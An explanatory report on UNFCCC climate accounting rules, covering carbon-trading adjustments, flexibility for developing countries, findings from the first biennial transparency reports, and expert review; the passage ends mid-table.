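Suppose that in 2030 country A emits 58 Mt against its target of 60 Mt. It sells 3 Mt of reductions to country E, which has emitted 43 Mt against a target of 40 Mt. The rules in decision 2/CMA.3, the UNFCCC guidance on these trades, prevent double counting with a "corresponding adjustment". Blank and colleagues compare it to a bank transfer, in which an entry in one account requires an opposite entry in the other:

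*emissions counted toward the pledge = actual emissions + reductions sold − reductions bought*

| In 2030 | Country A (seller) | Country E (buyer) | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual emissions | 58 Mt | 43 Mt | 101 Mt |
| Target | 60 Mt | 40 Mt | 100 Mt |
| Counted if only the buyer adjusts | 58 Mt | 40 Mt | 98 Mt |
| Counted if both adjust | 61 Mt | 40 Mt | 101 Mt |

After the adjustment, A misses its target, because it had only 2 Mt to spare and sold 3 Mt. Without the adjustment, both countries would appear to have met their targets, even though together they emitted 1 Mt more than they promised.

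The seller must make the adjustment even if the reduction comes from a sector outside its own pledge, and also when it authorises airlines to use the reduction to offset emissions from international flights. The buyer must use the reduction within the pledge period in which it occurred. When governments completed the rules in Baku in 2024, they also agreed that later changes to a deal must not lead to double counting, which Climate & Company's *COP29 Comprehensive Article 6 Debrief* (2024) calls a considerable win for the climate.

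Targets for a single year create a loophole. If A sold 20 Mt between 2021 and 2029 and nothing in 2030, an adjustment based only on sales in 2030 would be zero. Decision 2/CMA.3 provides two ways to close it, and a country must use the same one throughout the period. It can average its trades over the ten years, which in A's case means adding 20 / 10 = 2 Mt to its emissions in 2030. Or it can set out a path of emissions for the whole decade, adjust each year's emissions for that year's trades and compare the results with the path.

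The methods can give different results. With averaging, A just meets its target, since 58 + 2 = 60. With a path for the whole decade, A could still fail if it had emitted too much in earlier years. Governments knew that averages can mislead. The UNFCCC's *Matters relating to Article 6 of the Paris Agreement* (2021), the proposal before them on the last day in Glasgow, called for ways to measure how far each year's trades differ from the average. Technical work is to start in 2028 on a single method for use from 2031.

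### Trading with a pledge that is not in tonnes

Countries may also trade in units other than tonnes, such as renewable electricity. The seller then subtracts the traded amount from its own indicator and the buyer adds it to its own, the reverse of the adjustment for tonnes, because a higher value is better. Country C generated 35 of its 125 terawatt-hours of electricity from renewables in 2024, or 28 per cent. If it sold the right to count 5 of those terawatt-hours, it could count only 30, and its share would fall to 24 per cent.

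This works if the buyer also has a renewable energy target. A buyer with a target in tonnes would need a conversion rate, but there isn't an obvious one. Five terawatt-hours of wind power avoid roughly 5 Mt of carbon dioxide if they replace coal, about 2 Mt if they replace gas and almost nothing if they replace hydropower. An earlier UNFCCC draft called for guidance on converting between units, but the follow-up work listed in the Glasgow proposal did not include such guidance.

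A country that trades emission reductions must also restate its pledge in tonnes of CO2 equivalent or, if that is not possible, provide a method for doing so. If its pledge is a list of policies without numbers, it must estimate the emissions that result from the policies connected with the trade and apply the adjustment to those categories of emissions. This second rule covers only first NDCs and their updates.

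The rules are much stricter for countries that trade than for those that only report, because a buyer needs to know how many tonnes it is paying for. But only two Parties in the secretariat's survey reported any transfers, so few pledges have had to meet the stricter rules so far.

### Does the guidance make pledges comparable?

The argument that it does rests mainly on disclosure. Under the two annexes, every country must explain how it gets from its standardised inventory to its pledge. An analyst with D's forest figures can calculate all three results in the table above, whichever one D prefers, and then apply one method to every country.

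The same can work for a pledge to cut emissions per unit of GDP, but only after the target year, when the country's GDP for that year is known. Suppose a country emitted 100 Mt in its base year and promised to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 30 per cent. The pledge would allow it to emit 105 Mt if its economy grew by half, or 140 Mt if its economy doubled.

The wording of annex II largely supports the objection that it secures consistency only within one country. The annex requires a Party's reports to match its own pledge, and for most of the choices described here it requires the Party to explain what it chose but does not prescribe a choice. Two countries with identical emissions and forests could both promise a 20 per cent cut, follow the guidance and report results of 8 per cent and 28 per cent.

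For pledges in tonnes, I think the objection is right about the headline percentages but too pessimistic about the data behind them. Outsiders can redo the calculation if they have the expertise and time, and if countries publish the details. For pledges that set a renewable energy share or list policies, there may be nothing to recalculate. The guidance lets the country supply its own method, and describing that method clearly does not convert the result into tonnes.

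Negotiators deliberately left this unresolved. According to Raman, developed countries wanted all Parties to provide the same set of information about their pledges. A large bloc of developing countries wanted developed countries to follow a fixed list and everyone else to choose what to provide. The Umbrella Group, which included the United States, replied that separate rules would "hinder rather than build trust among Parties".

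On 7 December 2018, eight days before the decision, the co-chairs of the talks noted on a UNFCCC draft that the accounting sections still needed intensive work. The final text has one set of rules for all countries, but it asks for information about pledges "as applicable", so each country can apply the parts that fit its own pledge. When governments adopted the rules on carbon trading three years later, they affirmed that those rules would not infringe on the "nationally determined nature" of the pledges.

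The EU and its allies pressed in Antalya in 2026 for further rules on the features of pledges, so they evidently still considered the guidance too weak.

Blank and colleagues point out that the decisions are binding but do not specify how to do the accounting in practice, so they offer formulas and a spreadsheet. Their method is voluntary and covers only targets for greenhouse gas emissions. If many governments used it, their accounts would become more alike without any change in the rules.

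The Parties will begin reviewing both annexes in 2027 and aim to decide on any changes in 2028. By then, most will not yet have had to file a report under the accounting guidance.

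## Flexibility for developing countries

Article 13 of the Paris Agreement provides "flexibility" in reporting to developing countries that need it in light of their capacities. Under the UNFCCC reporting rules, this flexibility is fairly narrow. Twelve of the requirements have a looser version that a developing country may follow instead.

Each developing country decides for itself whether it needs flexibility. Paragraph 6 requires it to name the provision it is using, briefly explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when that capacity will improve. Reviewers may not question whether the need is real. The UNFCCC's *Compilation of examples of the application of flexibility provisions* (2026) includes a declaration from South Africa, which left the 1990s out of its emissions figures. Its government explained that data on major emitting sectors were hard to get under apartheid, in some cases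 because the law restricted access, and that it hoped to fill the gap by 2028.

A country cannot use flexibility to skip its report or to relax a rule that has no looser version. The least developed countries and small island developing states can do both, because they report at their discretion, and they need not explain a constraint or give a date. This discretion covers every country in the two groups, including Singapore, a wealthy city-state that the UN counts as a small island developing state. By June 2026, 27 countries from the two groups had filed a first report anyway, according to the UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026).

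Flexibility is also separate from the freedom to choose a pledge, which rich countries have too. A government that pledges a renewable energy share because it cannot measure its emissions well is not using a flexibility provision and does not have to explain that choice. A country can also use the simplest inventory methods without flexibility.

### The ordinary and the relaxed rules

| Subject (paragraph) | Ordinary rule | Relaxed rule |
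|---|---|---|
| Key categories (25) | Identify the sources and sinks that make up 95% of the total | At least 85% |
| Uncertainty (29) | Estimate it in numbers | Discuss it in words for key categories, if data for numbers are missing |
| Negligible sources (32) | May omit a source below 0.05% of national emissions or 0.5 Mt, whichever is lower; all omissions together stay below 0.1% | 0.1% or 1 Mt; together below 0.2% |
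| Quality control (34, 35) | Must write a plan and carry out checks | Encouraged to |
| Gases (48) | All seven | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any others in the pledge, in carbon trades or in earlier reports |
| Years covered (57) | Every year from 1990 | The pledge's reference year or period, and every year from 2020 |
| Latest year (58) | No more than two years before submission | Three years |
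| Effects of policies (85) | Estimate expected and achieved cuts, to the extent possible | Encouraged to |
| Projections (92) | Must report them | Encouraged to |
| Length of projections (95) | At least 15 years beyond the next year ending in 0 or 5 | To the end of the pledge |
| Detail of projections (102) | By sector and by gas, among other things | Less detailed method or coverage |

The 85 per cent threshold reduces the number of estimates that a country should make with more detailed methods. These methods are for key categories, which are sources or sinks with a large effect on the national total or its trend. To find key categories by size, statisticians rank all the categories and go down the list until they have covered 95 per cent of the total. If a country has ten categories that contribute 40, 25, 12, 8, 5, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 per cent, it needs the first seven to reach 95 per cent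 but only the first four to reach 85 per cent, so it can spend its money on improving fewer estimates.

Readers lose very little information under the relaxed rule on negligible sources. A country that emits 100 Mt a year can leave out almost 0.2 Mt instead of almost 0.1 Mt, and the uncertainty in a national inventory is usually far larger than that.

The shorter time series is a bigger loss. India reported emissions only for 2005, 2020, 2021 and 2022. Readers can compare 2022 with 2005, the reference year of India's pledge, but they cannot see emissions for 2006 to 2019. The only consecutive years start during the pandemic, when emissions in most countries were unusually low, so part of any rise after 2020 is a recovery.

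India also ended its projections in 2030, the last year of its pledge. Its table shows net emissions rising from 2,825 Mt in 2022 to 4,145 Mt in 2030. The columns for 2035 and 2040 contain only "FX", the mark for flexibility.

Several of the relaxed rules still require the data that a country's own pledge depends on. A country may leave out fluorinated gases unless its pledge covers them. It may skip most years before 2020 but must report its reference year, and it may shorten its projections as long as they reach the end of its pledge. However, paragraph 92 also lets it publish no projections at all.

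### No relaxed rule for the indicators

Paragraphs 64 to 79 of the UNFCCC reporting rules, which cover the pledge and its indicators, contain no flexibility provision, so Kenya has to follow them in full, as Japan does. Kenya cannot enter FX in an indicator's row, because FX has to refer to a specific flexibility provision.

The exception is that a developing country may skip projections of its key indicators under paragraph 92 or report them in less detail under paragraph 102. South Africa left them out, saying it lacked data and did not understand well enough what drives natural disturbances, such as wildfires. It still had to report past values of the same indicator.

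The relaxed inventory rules can affect an indicator indirectly. If a country's indicator is its emissions and its latest data are three years old, a report filed at the end of 2024 covers emissions only through 2021. For a pledge that runs from 2021 to 2030, the report can show only one year of progress.

Country B, whose reference point is a projected baseline, could decline to publish new projections but would still have to report the baseline's value.

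A government that cannot measure one indicator can also pick another. For example, it might track the status of an energy law because it has no reliable figures for energy use. This freedom may be why the indicator rules have no relaxed version. Oddly, though, a government must tell readers when it leaves a gas out of its inventory for lack of capacity, but not when it chooses a less informative indicator for the same reason.

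### How countries used the provisions

Of the 66 developing countries in the UNFCCC secretariat's survey of the first reports, 47 used at least one of the twelve provisions. The most common omissions in their reports were inventory data for some gases and sources, estimates of what policies achieve, and projections.

Officials at a February 2026 workshop in Bangkok described a similar pattern. Most of their countries had relaxed inventory rules, several had relaxed the rules on projections, and two the rule on policy effects, according to PATPA's *Flexibility and improvement in BTR2* (2026). PATPA, the Partnership on Transparency in the Paris Agreement, is a network for people who work on these reports.

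The constraints countries declared most often were weak institutions, a lack of technical skills and poor data. They also mentioned shortages of money, staff and time.

In nearly half the cases where a country used a provision, it gave no date for improvement, although paragraph 6 requires one. The most common dates were 2025 or the second report, in 2026. Many countries that reported fewer gases than the ordinary rule requires aimed for 2028. The second reports will provide the first good chance to check these estimates.

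The declarations in the UNFCCC compilation vary a great deal:

| Country | Provisions cited | Example of a reason | Date for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | 10 | Local officials had trouble with the language of the IPCC guidelines | Various, from 2025 to 2030 |
| Brazil | 5 | The government was still checking its projections | Second report for projections; 2028 for the missing gas |
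| India | 5 | No detailed data for separate gases | 5 or 10 years |
| Kenya | 4 | Lack of capacity to make projections | 2028 or 2030, if support is available |
| South Africa | 4 | The country's model only ran to 2030 | 2028 |
| United Arab Emirates | 6 | No waste data until recent years | "Under assessment" for four; three to four reporting cycles for two |

Brazil left out projections because of a delay in approving the results, not because it couldn't produce them. It followed the ordinary inventory rules on everything except the gas nitrogen trifluoride. India's estimated time frame of ten years would cover about five more reports, while an entry of "under assessment" hardly gives a time frame.

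India's list also cites a wrong rule. One of its five provisions is paragraph 98, which requires projections by sector and by gas and has no relaxed version of its own. India's table adds wording to it from paragraph 92. The omission was probably still allowed, since paragraph 102 permits less detailed coverage.

Other countries have found the provisions confusing too. In the UNFCCC report of June 2026, one Party says that flexibility can hinder reporting without clear guidance and technical support. Another asks for a manual so that review teams all treat the provisions the same way.

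### Staff, money and missing indicators

The provisions do not address some of the problems that developing countries complain about most. Many countries (more than 20, as the June 2026 report uses the word) depend on a few trained people in a central climate office, and lose the knowledge of how to compile the report when those people leave. Many also rely heavily on foreign consultants to compile inventories, model future emissions and prepare the information on NDC progress.

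Funding problems can make reporting harder for developing countries. Article 13 states that these countries "shall" receive support for their reporting, and much of the money comes through an international fund, the Global Environment Facility (GEF). Many countries told the secretariat that applications are long and complicated and that each agency handling the money has its own procedures. Funding usually covers one project at a time, so a country can lose its reporting team between reports. India said that late GEF payments left it less than two years to prepare its first report.

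Small island states also complain that the reporting software suits large emitters better than it suits them. Projections are harder for small economies too, because one storm or a bad year for trade can upset any forecast.

Many countries found it difficult to track their NDCs because there are no standardised metrics and indicators, and because they lacked data. This is the complaint that matters most for self-chosen indicators. A smaller group worried that they lacked the money to develop their own indicators. A few pointed out that a government has to consider the cost of collecting data before choosing an indicator.

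The freedom to choose an indicator is also a burden, because each government has to design a measure, find the data and write down a method. A small climate office may have nobody who has done this before. For the emissions inventory, the same office can use a default factor from the IPCC guidelines.

The UNFCCC's *Problems, constraints, lessons learned and capacity-building needs in preparing national communications* (2026) draws on the latest reports of 157 developing countries, including some older types of report. A lack of practical guidance, tools and methods accounts for 7 per cent of the reported problems with inventories but 18 per cent of those with reporting on climate policies and NDC progress. The second category includes estimating the effects of policies, so indicators cannot explain the whole difference. Of the 157 countries, 149 reported at least one problem with inventories,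 most often a lack of good data.

### Should countries judge their own need?

Supporters of self-declared flexibility argue first that it brings more countries in. C2ES says flexibility is meant to broaden participation and let developing countries learn from one round to the next. Participants at PATPA's 2025 retreat concluded that it had made complete reports possible despite limited capacity. That is plausible, though "complete" here means complete by the relaxed standard, and nobody knows how many countries would have reported without flexibility. Even with flexibility, countries had trouble collecting the required information, according to PATPA's *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Report* (2025).

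The evidence for learning is better. Many countries told the UNFCCC secretariat that experience with the older reports had helped them with the new ones, and that writing the first report had shown them where they lacked data. But a government learns only if the people who did the work are still there two years later. Where consultants compiled the inventory, much of the experience may have left with them.

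The fairness argument is that a poor country's statistical office should not immediately have to meet the same standard as a rich country's. But the United Arab Emirates, which is rich, used more of the flexibility provisions than Kenya. The Emirates explained that responsibility for its inventory had passed through three bodies and that old files were hard to trace. Money does not quickly recover lost records, but it does buy software and trained staff. Even so, a richer country is not expected to improve any sooner under the rules.

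Critics also object that nobody outside the country tests whether it really lacks capacity. Such a test would require foreign experts to judge the competence of a government's ministries, which is hard to reconcile with a "non-intrusive" system. For several provisions, the test would hardly justify the dispute it would cause. A false claim about negligible sources, for example, would hide perhaps 0.1 Mt of emissions out of 100 Mt. False claims matter more for projections, because a government whose model shows that it will miss its target has a reason not to publish the result, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was unable to produce a projection or unwilling to publish one.

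The other objection is that no date is binding. A country can miss its own deadline, set a new one and keep using the relaxed rule indefinitely. There are only a few safeguards, such as the duty to keep reporting any gas it has reported before. The usual defence is that progress depends on money that other countries have promised, so a fixed deadline could penalise a country like Kenya for a donor's delay. This is a good reason not to make the dates binding, but countries can still give them. Kenya and the Philippines both gave dates that were conditional on support.

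## What the first reports contained and what they showed

The first biennial transparency reports were due by 31 December 2024, and 86 Parties filed one in time. Moosmann (2025), in *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement*, a working paper from the German research institute Oeko-Institut, counted the EU and each of its member states separately to reach this total. Punctuality varied a lot between groups:

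| Group | Parties | Reports on time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries on the 1992 Convention's list of industrialised states | 43 | 33 | 77% |
| Other countries that had to report | 77 | 40 | 52% |
| Least developed countries and small island states, which may choose | 75 | 13 | 17% |

Of the 120 Parties required to report, 73 met the deadline. Twelve more submitted only one component, usually an inventory. Moosmann suggests possible reasons for the delays but did not investigate them: a shortage of resources, slow government approval and trouble with the reporting software, which the secretariat was still changing in December 2024.

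Most of the industrialised countries that missed the deadline caught up within weeks. *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) gives a total of 105 reports by 27 February 2025, or 78 with the EU as a single Party. The 90 reports still missing were all from countries outside the industrialised list. The UNFCCC secretariat had only 101 reports in mid-April, probably because it counted EU member states differently. It recorded four that had not yet filed, while the paper's two totals differ by 27, which implies that the paper counted every member state.

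After that the reports came in more slowly. There were 110 by the end of September 2025, according to the UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025), and 138 by October 2026, according to *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, a brief from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability. The 19 November 2026 draft of the UNFCCC cover decision that governments failed to adopt in Antalya listed 140. None of these three sources specifies how it counts the EU, but their totals are consistent with the earlier ones only if the member states are counted separately. Counting the EU as one Party would reduce the 140 to about 113.

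The Center for Global Sustainability calls the first round a solid start and a sign that a diverse range of governments take their duties seriously. That seems fair for a system that cannot punish anyone. But 27 of the reports filed by June 2026 came from countries for which reporting is optional. If the total was 140 in November, nearly two years after the deadline, at most 113 of the 120 Parties required to report had done so.

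Colombia filed the first report of the second round on 8 August 2026, according to UN Climate Change's *Colombia becomes first country to submit its second Biennial Transparency Report* (2026).

### What countries chose to measure

Of the 86 early reports that Moosmann examined, 85 had a section on progress toward the country's pledge. The exception was Uzbekistan, which filed only an inventory chapter at first and added the rest later.

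The secretariat's October 2025 synthesis gives the fullest account of what those sections contained. It covers reports received by 15 April 2025 from 79 Parties, which produced about 75 per cent of global emissions in 2020. It counts the EU and its members as one Party because they have a joint target. Some 40 reports have arrived since, and the secretariat compiled another synthesis in 2026, so the figures below describe only the earlier reporters, which may well have better data than those that filed late.

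The 79 Parties reported 248 indicators, most of them quantifiable. Sixty Parties used a single indicator, and the other 19 used between 2 and 37 each, with an average of about ten.

Most governments chose indicators close to the greenhouse gas inventory, though they could have chosen almost anything relevant to their pledges. Sixty-five of the 79 had pledges stated purely in terms of greenhouse gases. Twelve had several targets, often mixing emissions with other things, and only two had pledges that consisted of policies or of actions with lower emissions as a side benefit. Governments probably favored the inventory partly because every Party has to compile one anyway, so a government that pledges an emissions figure already has most of what it needs for its indicator.

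Even the emissions indicators were not all alike, though. The secretariat's examples include:

- total net emissions, and total emissions without forests and other land use
- cumulative emissions over several years
- carbon dioxide from particular sectors
- trends in methane
- the carbon intensity of energy
- emission reductions
- the deviation from a projected baseline.

The last two are different from the rest. A country can look up its emissions in its inventory, but to report how much its policies reduced them, it has to estimate what emissions would have been without those policies.

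Besides emissions, countries tracked indicators such as the non-fossil share of energy, wind and solar capacity, the percentage of land under forest and fossil fuel use by vehicles. The secretariat's list of examples includes "hydrogen economy development", which has no obvious unit.

### What was missing

Twenty of the 79 Parties either left out table 4, which should contain the indicators' values, or submitted it completely blank. The secretariat searched the text of these Parties' reports for the same information.

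The secretariat could not assess 11 Parties because their indicators, reference points or baselines were missing or inconsistent. Even if all 11 were among the 20 without a usable table, it assessed the other nine from their prose. That gives some support to the governments that wanted to allow a narrative format. But its staff had to search long reports for numbers that belonged in a few table cells, and a journalist or campaigner is less likely to do that.

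The secretariat did not fill gaps with estimates or outside data, even when a missing value was publicly available in an international energy database. The synthesis therefore reflects only what governments reported, but a country can avoid an unfavourable verdict by leaving out a number. Nothing in the synthesis suggests that any country did this on purpose, and many developing countries had trouble collecting data.

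Pingault and Martius, writing for the forestry research organisation CIFOR-ICRAF, instead developed a framework for screening the same reports and scoring their transparency on two dimensions, Data and Governance. The score measures the quality of the reporting rather than climate progress, so a government that thoroughly documents rising emissions should score higher than one that reports a fall without explaining where the figure came from.

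### The results by type of pledge

The secretariat judged each country's progress only against the part of its pledge that did not depend on foreign support.

Of the 68 Parties it could assess, 50 had made progress, 10 needed additional efforts and 8 had mixed results:

| Type of pledge | Parties | Progress | Additional efforts needed | Mixed | Could not assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut below a projected baseline | 28 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
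| Cut from a base year | 23 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Several targets | 12 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Fixed level of emissions | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut in emissions per unit of GDP | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emissions budget | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching or keeping net zero | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying out policies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Side benefits of other actions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **79** | **50** | **10** | **8** | **11** |

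The 50 Parties that showed progress produced 58.6 per cent of global emissions in 2020, so larger emitters in the sample generally did better than smaller ones.

All 19 of the baseline pledges that the secretariat could assess showed progress, compared with 15 of the 22 base-year pledges. All three pledges to cut emissions per unit of GDP, which like baseline pledges allow total emissions to rise, also showed progress. Of the 30 pledges that limit emissions directly, through a base year, a fixed level or a budget, 20 showed progress.

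The difference between baseline and base-year pledges is unlikely to be due to chance. If the seven poor results had been distributed at random among those 41 Parties, all seven would have been in the base-year group only about once in 130 times.

### Yardstick or performance?

The secretariat asked whether emissions had moved closer to the target for base-year pledges and whether they had stayed below the forecast for baseline pledges.

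The second question is much easier to pass. Country B, the invented country with a baseline pledge, let its emissions rise by 15 per cent in four years and was still below its forecast. If the secretariat had asked whether B's emissions were falling, B would have failed.

The base-year countries can also be judged on the easier question, which for them is whether emissions were below the starting value. The secretariat lists an indicator on the wrong side of its reference point as one of three possible outcomes, and notes that it observed no such case. The seven base-year countries with poor results were therefore apparently still below their starting values, although their emissions had risen during the reporting period. All 22 base-year countries would have passed on the easier question, as the 19 baseline countries did, so the whole difference between the two groups could be due to the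 question each was judged on.

Missing data weaken the comparison further. The secretariat could not assess 9 of the 28 baseline pledges, compared with 2 of the other 51. If all nine had been above their baselines, the success rate would have been 19 out of 28, or 68 per cent, the same as for base-year pledges. It is unlikely that all nine failed, but countries with too little data to compare with a forecast may also have weak climate policies.

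The rule about conditional pledges probably helped as well. Suppose a country promises to stay 10 per cent below its baseline on its own and 30 per cent below it with foreign money. If it receives most of the money and gets to 12 per cent, it has still beaten the 10 per cent target, which is the only one the secretariat considered. Conditional promises are common among developing countries, which also tend to be the ones that set targets against a baseline.

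The baseline countries may really have performed better. Solar and wind power became much cheaper after many of the forecasts were made, and a government that took advantage of this would have ended up below its baseline for a good reason. Checking this would require comparing how emissions changed in each group, then estimating how much of the change was due to policy. The inventories contain the data for the first step, but the table of verdicts does not.

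The seven poor results among the base-year pledges are more informative than the 19 good results among the baseline pledges. A country that moves away from an absolute target has increased its emissions, whatever the reason, but a country that stays below a forecast may have worked hard or may have had a generous forecast. The secretariat suggests that emissions may have risen because economic growth and energy demand after the pandemic outpaced climate policy, or because legal, technical and financial obstacles held policies back.

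### Two unusual years

Most first reports were meant to cover 2021 and 2022, but some Parties gave indicator values for only one of those years, so their values cannot show a trend. The secretariat warns that even two years are a poor basis for judging a trend, and that the pandemic and the recovery from it affected emissions in both years.

The pandemic probably also widened the gap between the two kinds of pledge. For example, a government with emissions of 100 million tonnes (Mt) in 2019 might have forecast growth of 3 per cent a year, to 109 Mt in 2022. If the pandemic cut emissions to 95 Mt in 2020 and they then grew at the forecast rate, they would have reached 98 Mt in 2021 and 101 Mt in 2022. The country would then have been 8 per cent below its baseline without having done anything to cut emissions.

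A second country with the same emissions but a base-year pledge would have moved 3 Mt further from its target between 2021 and 2022. The same recession and recovery would have given one country a good result and the other a bad one. How often this happened depends on when governments made their forecasts, because a baseline made after the pandemic would already have included the slump.

The second reports should be more useful because a country that files on time can also cover 2023 and 2024, and four years are enough to see whether a rise in 2022 was only a rebound. The baseline problem will remain, because a forecast that was too high for 2022 is likely to be too high for 2024.

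### China and the pledges with several targets

China has a pledge with several parts. In the version of 2021, it promised that by 2030 it would:

- bring its carbon dioxide emissions to a peak
- cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by more than 65 per cent from 2005
- raise the non-fossil share of primary energy to about 25 per cent
- increase the volume of wood in its forests by 6 billion cubic metres from 2005
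- have more than 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power.

In a structured summary, each of these needs its own row and unit, and there is no sensible way to add them up.

The secretariat's table does not name countries, but China must be among the 50 Parties with progress. The 79 Parties produced about 75 per cent of global emissions and those 50 produced 58.6 per cent, which leaves about 16 per cent for the other 29. China alone produces more than a quarter. It is presumably one of the four Parties with several targets whose indicators all moved in the right direction.

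The one exception to "all" is peaking targets, which the secretariat did not assess. China's peaking target is the part of its pledge that deals most directly with rising emissions, but nobody could assess it. The other four parts can all improve, giving the world's largest emitter a good result, while its emissions go up. A country can build solar farms, plant trees, raise its non-fossil share and get more output from each tonne of carbon dioxide, and still burn more coal each year if its economy grows fast enough.

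A two-year reporting lag can also leave out a lot of progress. China reached its wind and solar target in July 2024, about six years early, but its report didn't cover this because the reporting period ended in 2022.

Eight of the twelve Parties with several targets had mixed results. A country with more targets has more chances to miss one, so this group would tend to look worse than the others even if its governments were equally competent. If a government has an independent 80 per cent chance of progress on each target, it will make progress on all of them 80 per cent of the time with one target, but only 33 per cent of the time with five. A country that wants to show progress on every target therefore has a reason to promise less, or to promise fewer things, even though readers learn more from several indicators than from one.

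### Budgets, neutrality and side benefits

The secretariat's test allows a country to use 20 per cent of a ten-year emissions budget in the first two years. By that test, two of the three countries with emissions budgets were using them slightly too fast.

This test is stricter than it looks. Suppose country A emitted 100 Mt in 2020 and plans to reach 60 Mt in 2030 by cutting its emissions by 4 Mt every year. It will emit 780 Mt over the decade, so it sets that as its budget. In the first two years it emits 96 Mt and 92 Mt, a total of 188 Mt, or 24 per cent of the budget. The test allows only 20 per cent, or 156 Mt, so A would appear to be using its budget too fast even though it was exactly on course.

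Any country that plans to cut its emissions steadily will use more of its budget in the early years. The two countries may therefore have been following their plans, or they may have been delaying cuts, which the test is meant to detect. It would be better to compare each country's emissions with its planned emissions for each year, if it has published them.

The two countries with neutrality targets had already reached them and only had to stay there, so "progress" for them means that nothing got worse. The formula for the share of the way to a target doesn't work in such a case, because it divides by zero when the starting value and the target are both zero.

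The verdicts for the two pledges without an emissions or energy target are the hardest to interpret. The secretariat found that both countries were carrying out their policies across various sectors and had reported what the policies covered and how far along they were. Almost any government would probably pass this test, since even one moving far too slowly would have some policy to report.

Countries whose pledges are based on side benefits report the social and economic consequences of climate policies in table 12. None of the Parties that met the first deadline had a pledge explicitly of this kind, according to Moosmann, but two of them used the table. Ecuador reported good and bad consequences of its own climate measures and what it was doing about the bad ones. Niger instead described how it supports vulnerable groups.

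By April 2025, ten Parties had filled in table 12, though only one had a pledge that required it. They reported benefits such as better public health, new jobs and access to electricity, and costs such as lost jobs, higher energy prices and lower revenue for some industries. Another 29 Parties discussed similar effects in the text of their reports. Governments evidently found the subject worth reporting, but the ten accounts cover such different things that they do not provide a common measure.

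### Progress and being on track

A country can make progress every year and still miss its target by a wide margin. In its original version, Country A had gone only a quarter of the way to its target after four of its ten years, but it would have counted as making progress.

This is why the figure of 50 Parties with progress is less reassuring than it sounds. The secretariat cautions that several Parties may need to speed up to keep their 2025 or 2030 targets within reach. Total emissions rose between 2005 and 2021 in a group of reporting Parties that account for 69 per cent of global emissions. This rise is consistent with the reported progress because the periods differ and many of the pledges allow growth.

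Studies of whether countries will meet their targets have been more pessimistic. Moosmann's early look at some of the large emitters suggested that they would need to do more to meet their 2030 pledges. *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* (Elliott, 2026), a study for the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, used the transparency reports to measure progress toward the 2030 targets that G20 countries had submitted in 2020 and 2021. The G20 is a group of major economies that produces more than three quarters of the world's annual emissions, and the study called what the reports reveal "sobering". Elliott looked at the older targets because governments have since made new pledges for 2035, which are hard to believe from a country that is not keeping its old ones.

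The lists of policies in the reports are a poor guide to whether a country is on track. Parties reported 4,816 policies and gave a numerical estimate of the effect for 44 per cent of them. The estimates from 46 Parties add up to a saving of 7.2 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2030. Much of that saving has already happened, because many of the estimates compare a policy with a hypothetical world without it, sometimes one based on market conditions decades ago. The total therefore can't be subtracted from today's emissions. Only 655 of the policies had an estimate of what they had achieved so far, while 1,672 had an estimate of what they were expected to achieve.

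Projections are more helpful because they start from actual emissions and account for economic growth. Thirty Parties, counting the EU as one, projected their 2030 emissions under policies they had already adopted. Together they expect to emit 8 per cent less than in 2020, excluding land use. With planned policies included, the expected reduction is 11.5 per cent, but 16 of the 30 did not report the effect of planned policies, so the secretariat reused their projections under adopted policies.

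These 30 Parties account for less than a third of global emissions, and the synthesis has no comparable projections for the rest. The rules do not normally count projections as evidence of progress, but a reader in 2026 needs some way to look ahead to judge whether a country will keep a promise for 2030.

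## Who checks the indicators and what they may not question

After a government files its transparency report, a team of experts reviews it, and other governments can then question it in public. If the report never arrives, a compliance committee can take up the matter. The expert reviewers are not allowed to call an indicator poor, and nobody in this process can make a country replace a poor indicator.

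### Technical expert review

The UNFCCC secretariat picks reviewers from a roster of people nominated by governments and intergovernmental organisations. Reviewers must first complete a training programme, and they act as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Every team has two leaders, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and no team may review the same country twice in a row.

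The UNFCCC rules provide for four kinds of review:

| Format | How it works | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| In-country | The team visits, with the country's consent | The first report, and at least two reports in ten years, including the one on whether the country achieved its pledge |
| Centralized | The team meets in one place and may review several countries | Between visits, or instead of one for a developing country that needs flexibility |
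| Desk | Reviewers work from their own countries | At most once in five years, and never for the report on achievement |
| Simplified | The secretariat checks an inventory for completeness and consistency | Years in which a country files only an inventory |

The secretariat agrees on the dates of a review at least 14 weeks ahead, and the reviewers send preliminary questions at least four weeks before the review week. After that week, they have two months to draft their report. The country then has a month to comment, or three months if it is a developing country that needs longer, and the reviewers have another month to finish. These steps add up to about seven and a half months, or nine and a half with the longer comment period, and the limit is twelve months.

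### What reviewers may and may not do

Under paragraph 146, the team checks whether a report follows the reporting rules and "considers" how far the country has carried out and achieved its pledge. It also considers any support the country has given to others, identifies areas for improvement and helps developing countries work out what capacity they lack.

Paragraph 149 lists what the team may not do:

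- make political judgments
- review whether the pledge, the country's description of it or its chosen indicators are adequate or appropriate
- review whether the country's domestic policies are adequate
- review whether the support it gives is adequate
- review a developing country's decision to use flexibility, the dates it has set itself for improvement, or whether it could have managed without flexibility.

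Reviewers can therefore confirm that country A's emissions are 10 per cent below their 2020 level, but they may not say that 60 Mt is a weak target or that A's carbon tax is too low.

When reviewers find a fault, they make a "recommendation" if the country has broken a "shall" rule and an "encouragement" if the rule is weaker. There is no penalty for ignoring either. Suppose that country C, which tracks the renewable share of its electricity, is a developing country:

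| What reviewers notice about country C | What they may do |
|---|---|
| Its pledge would allow its emissions to rise | Nothing |
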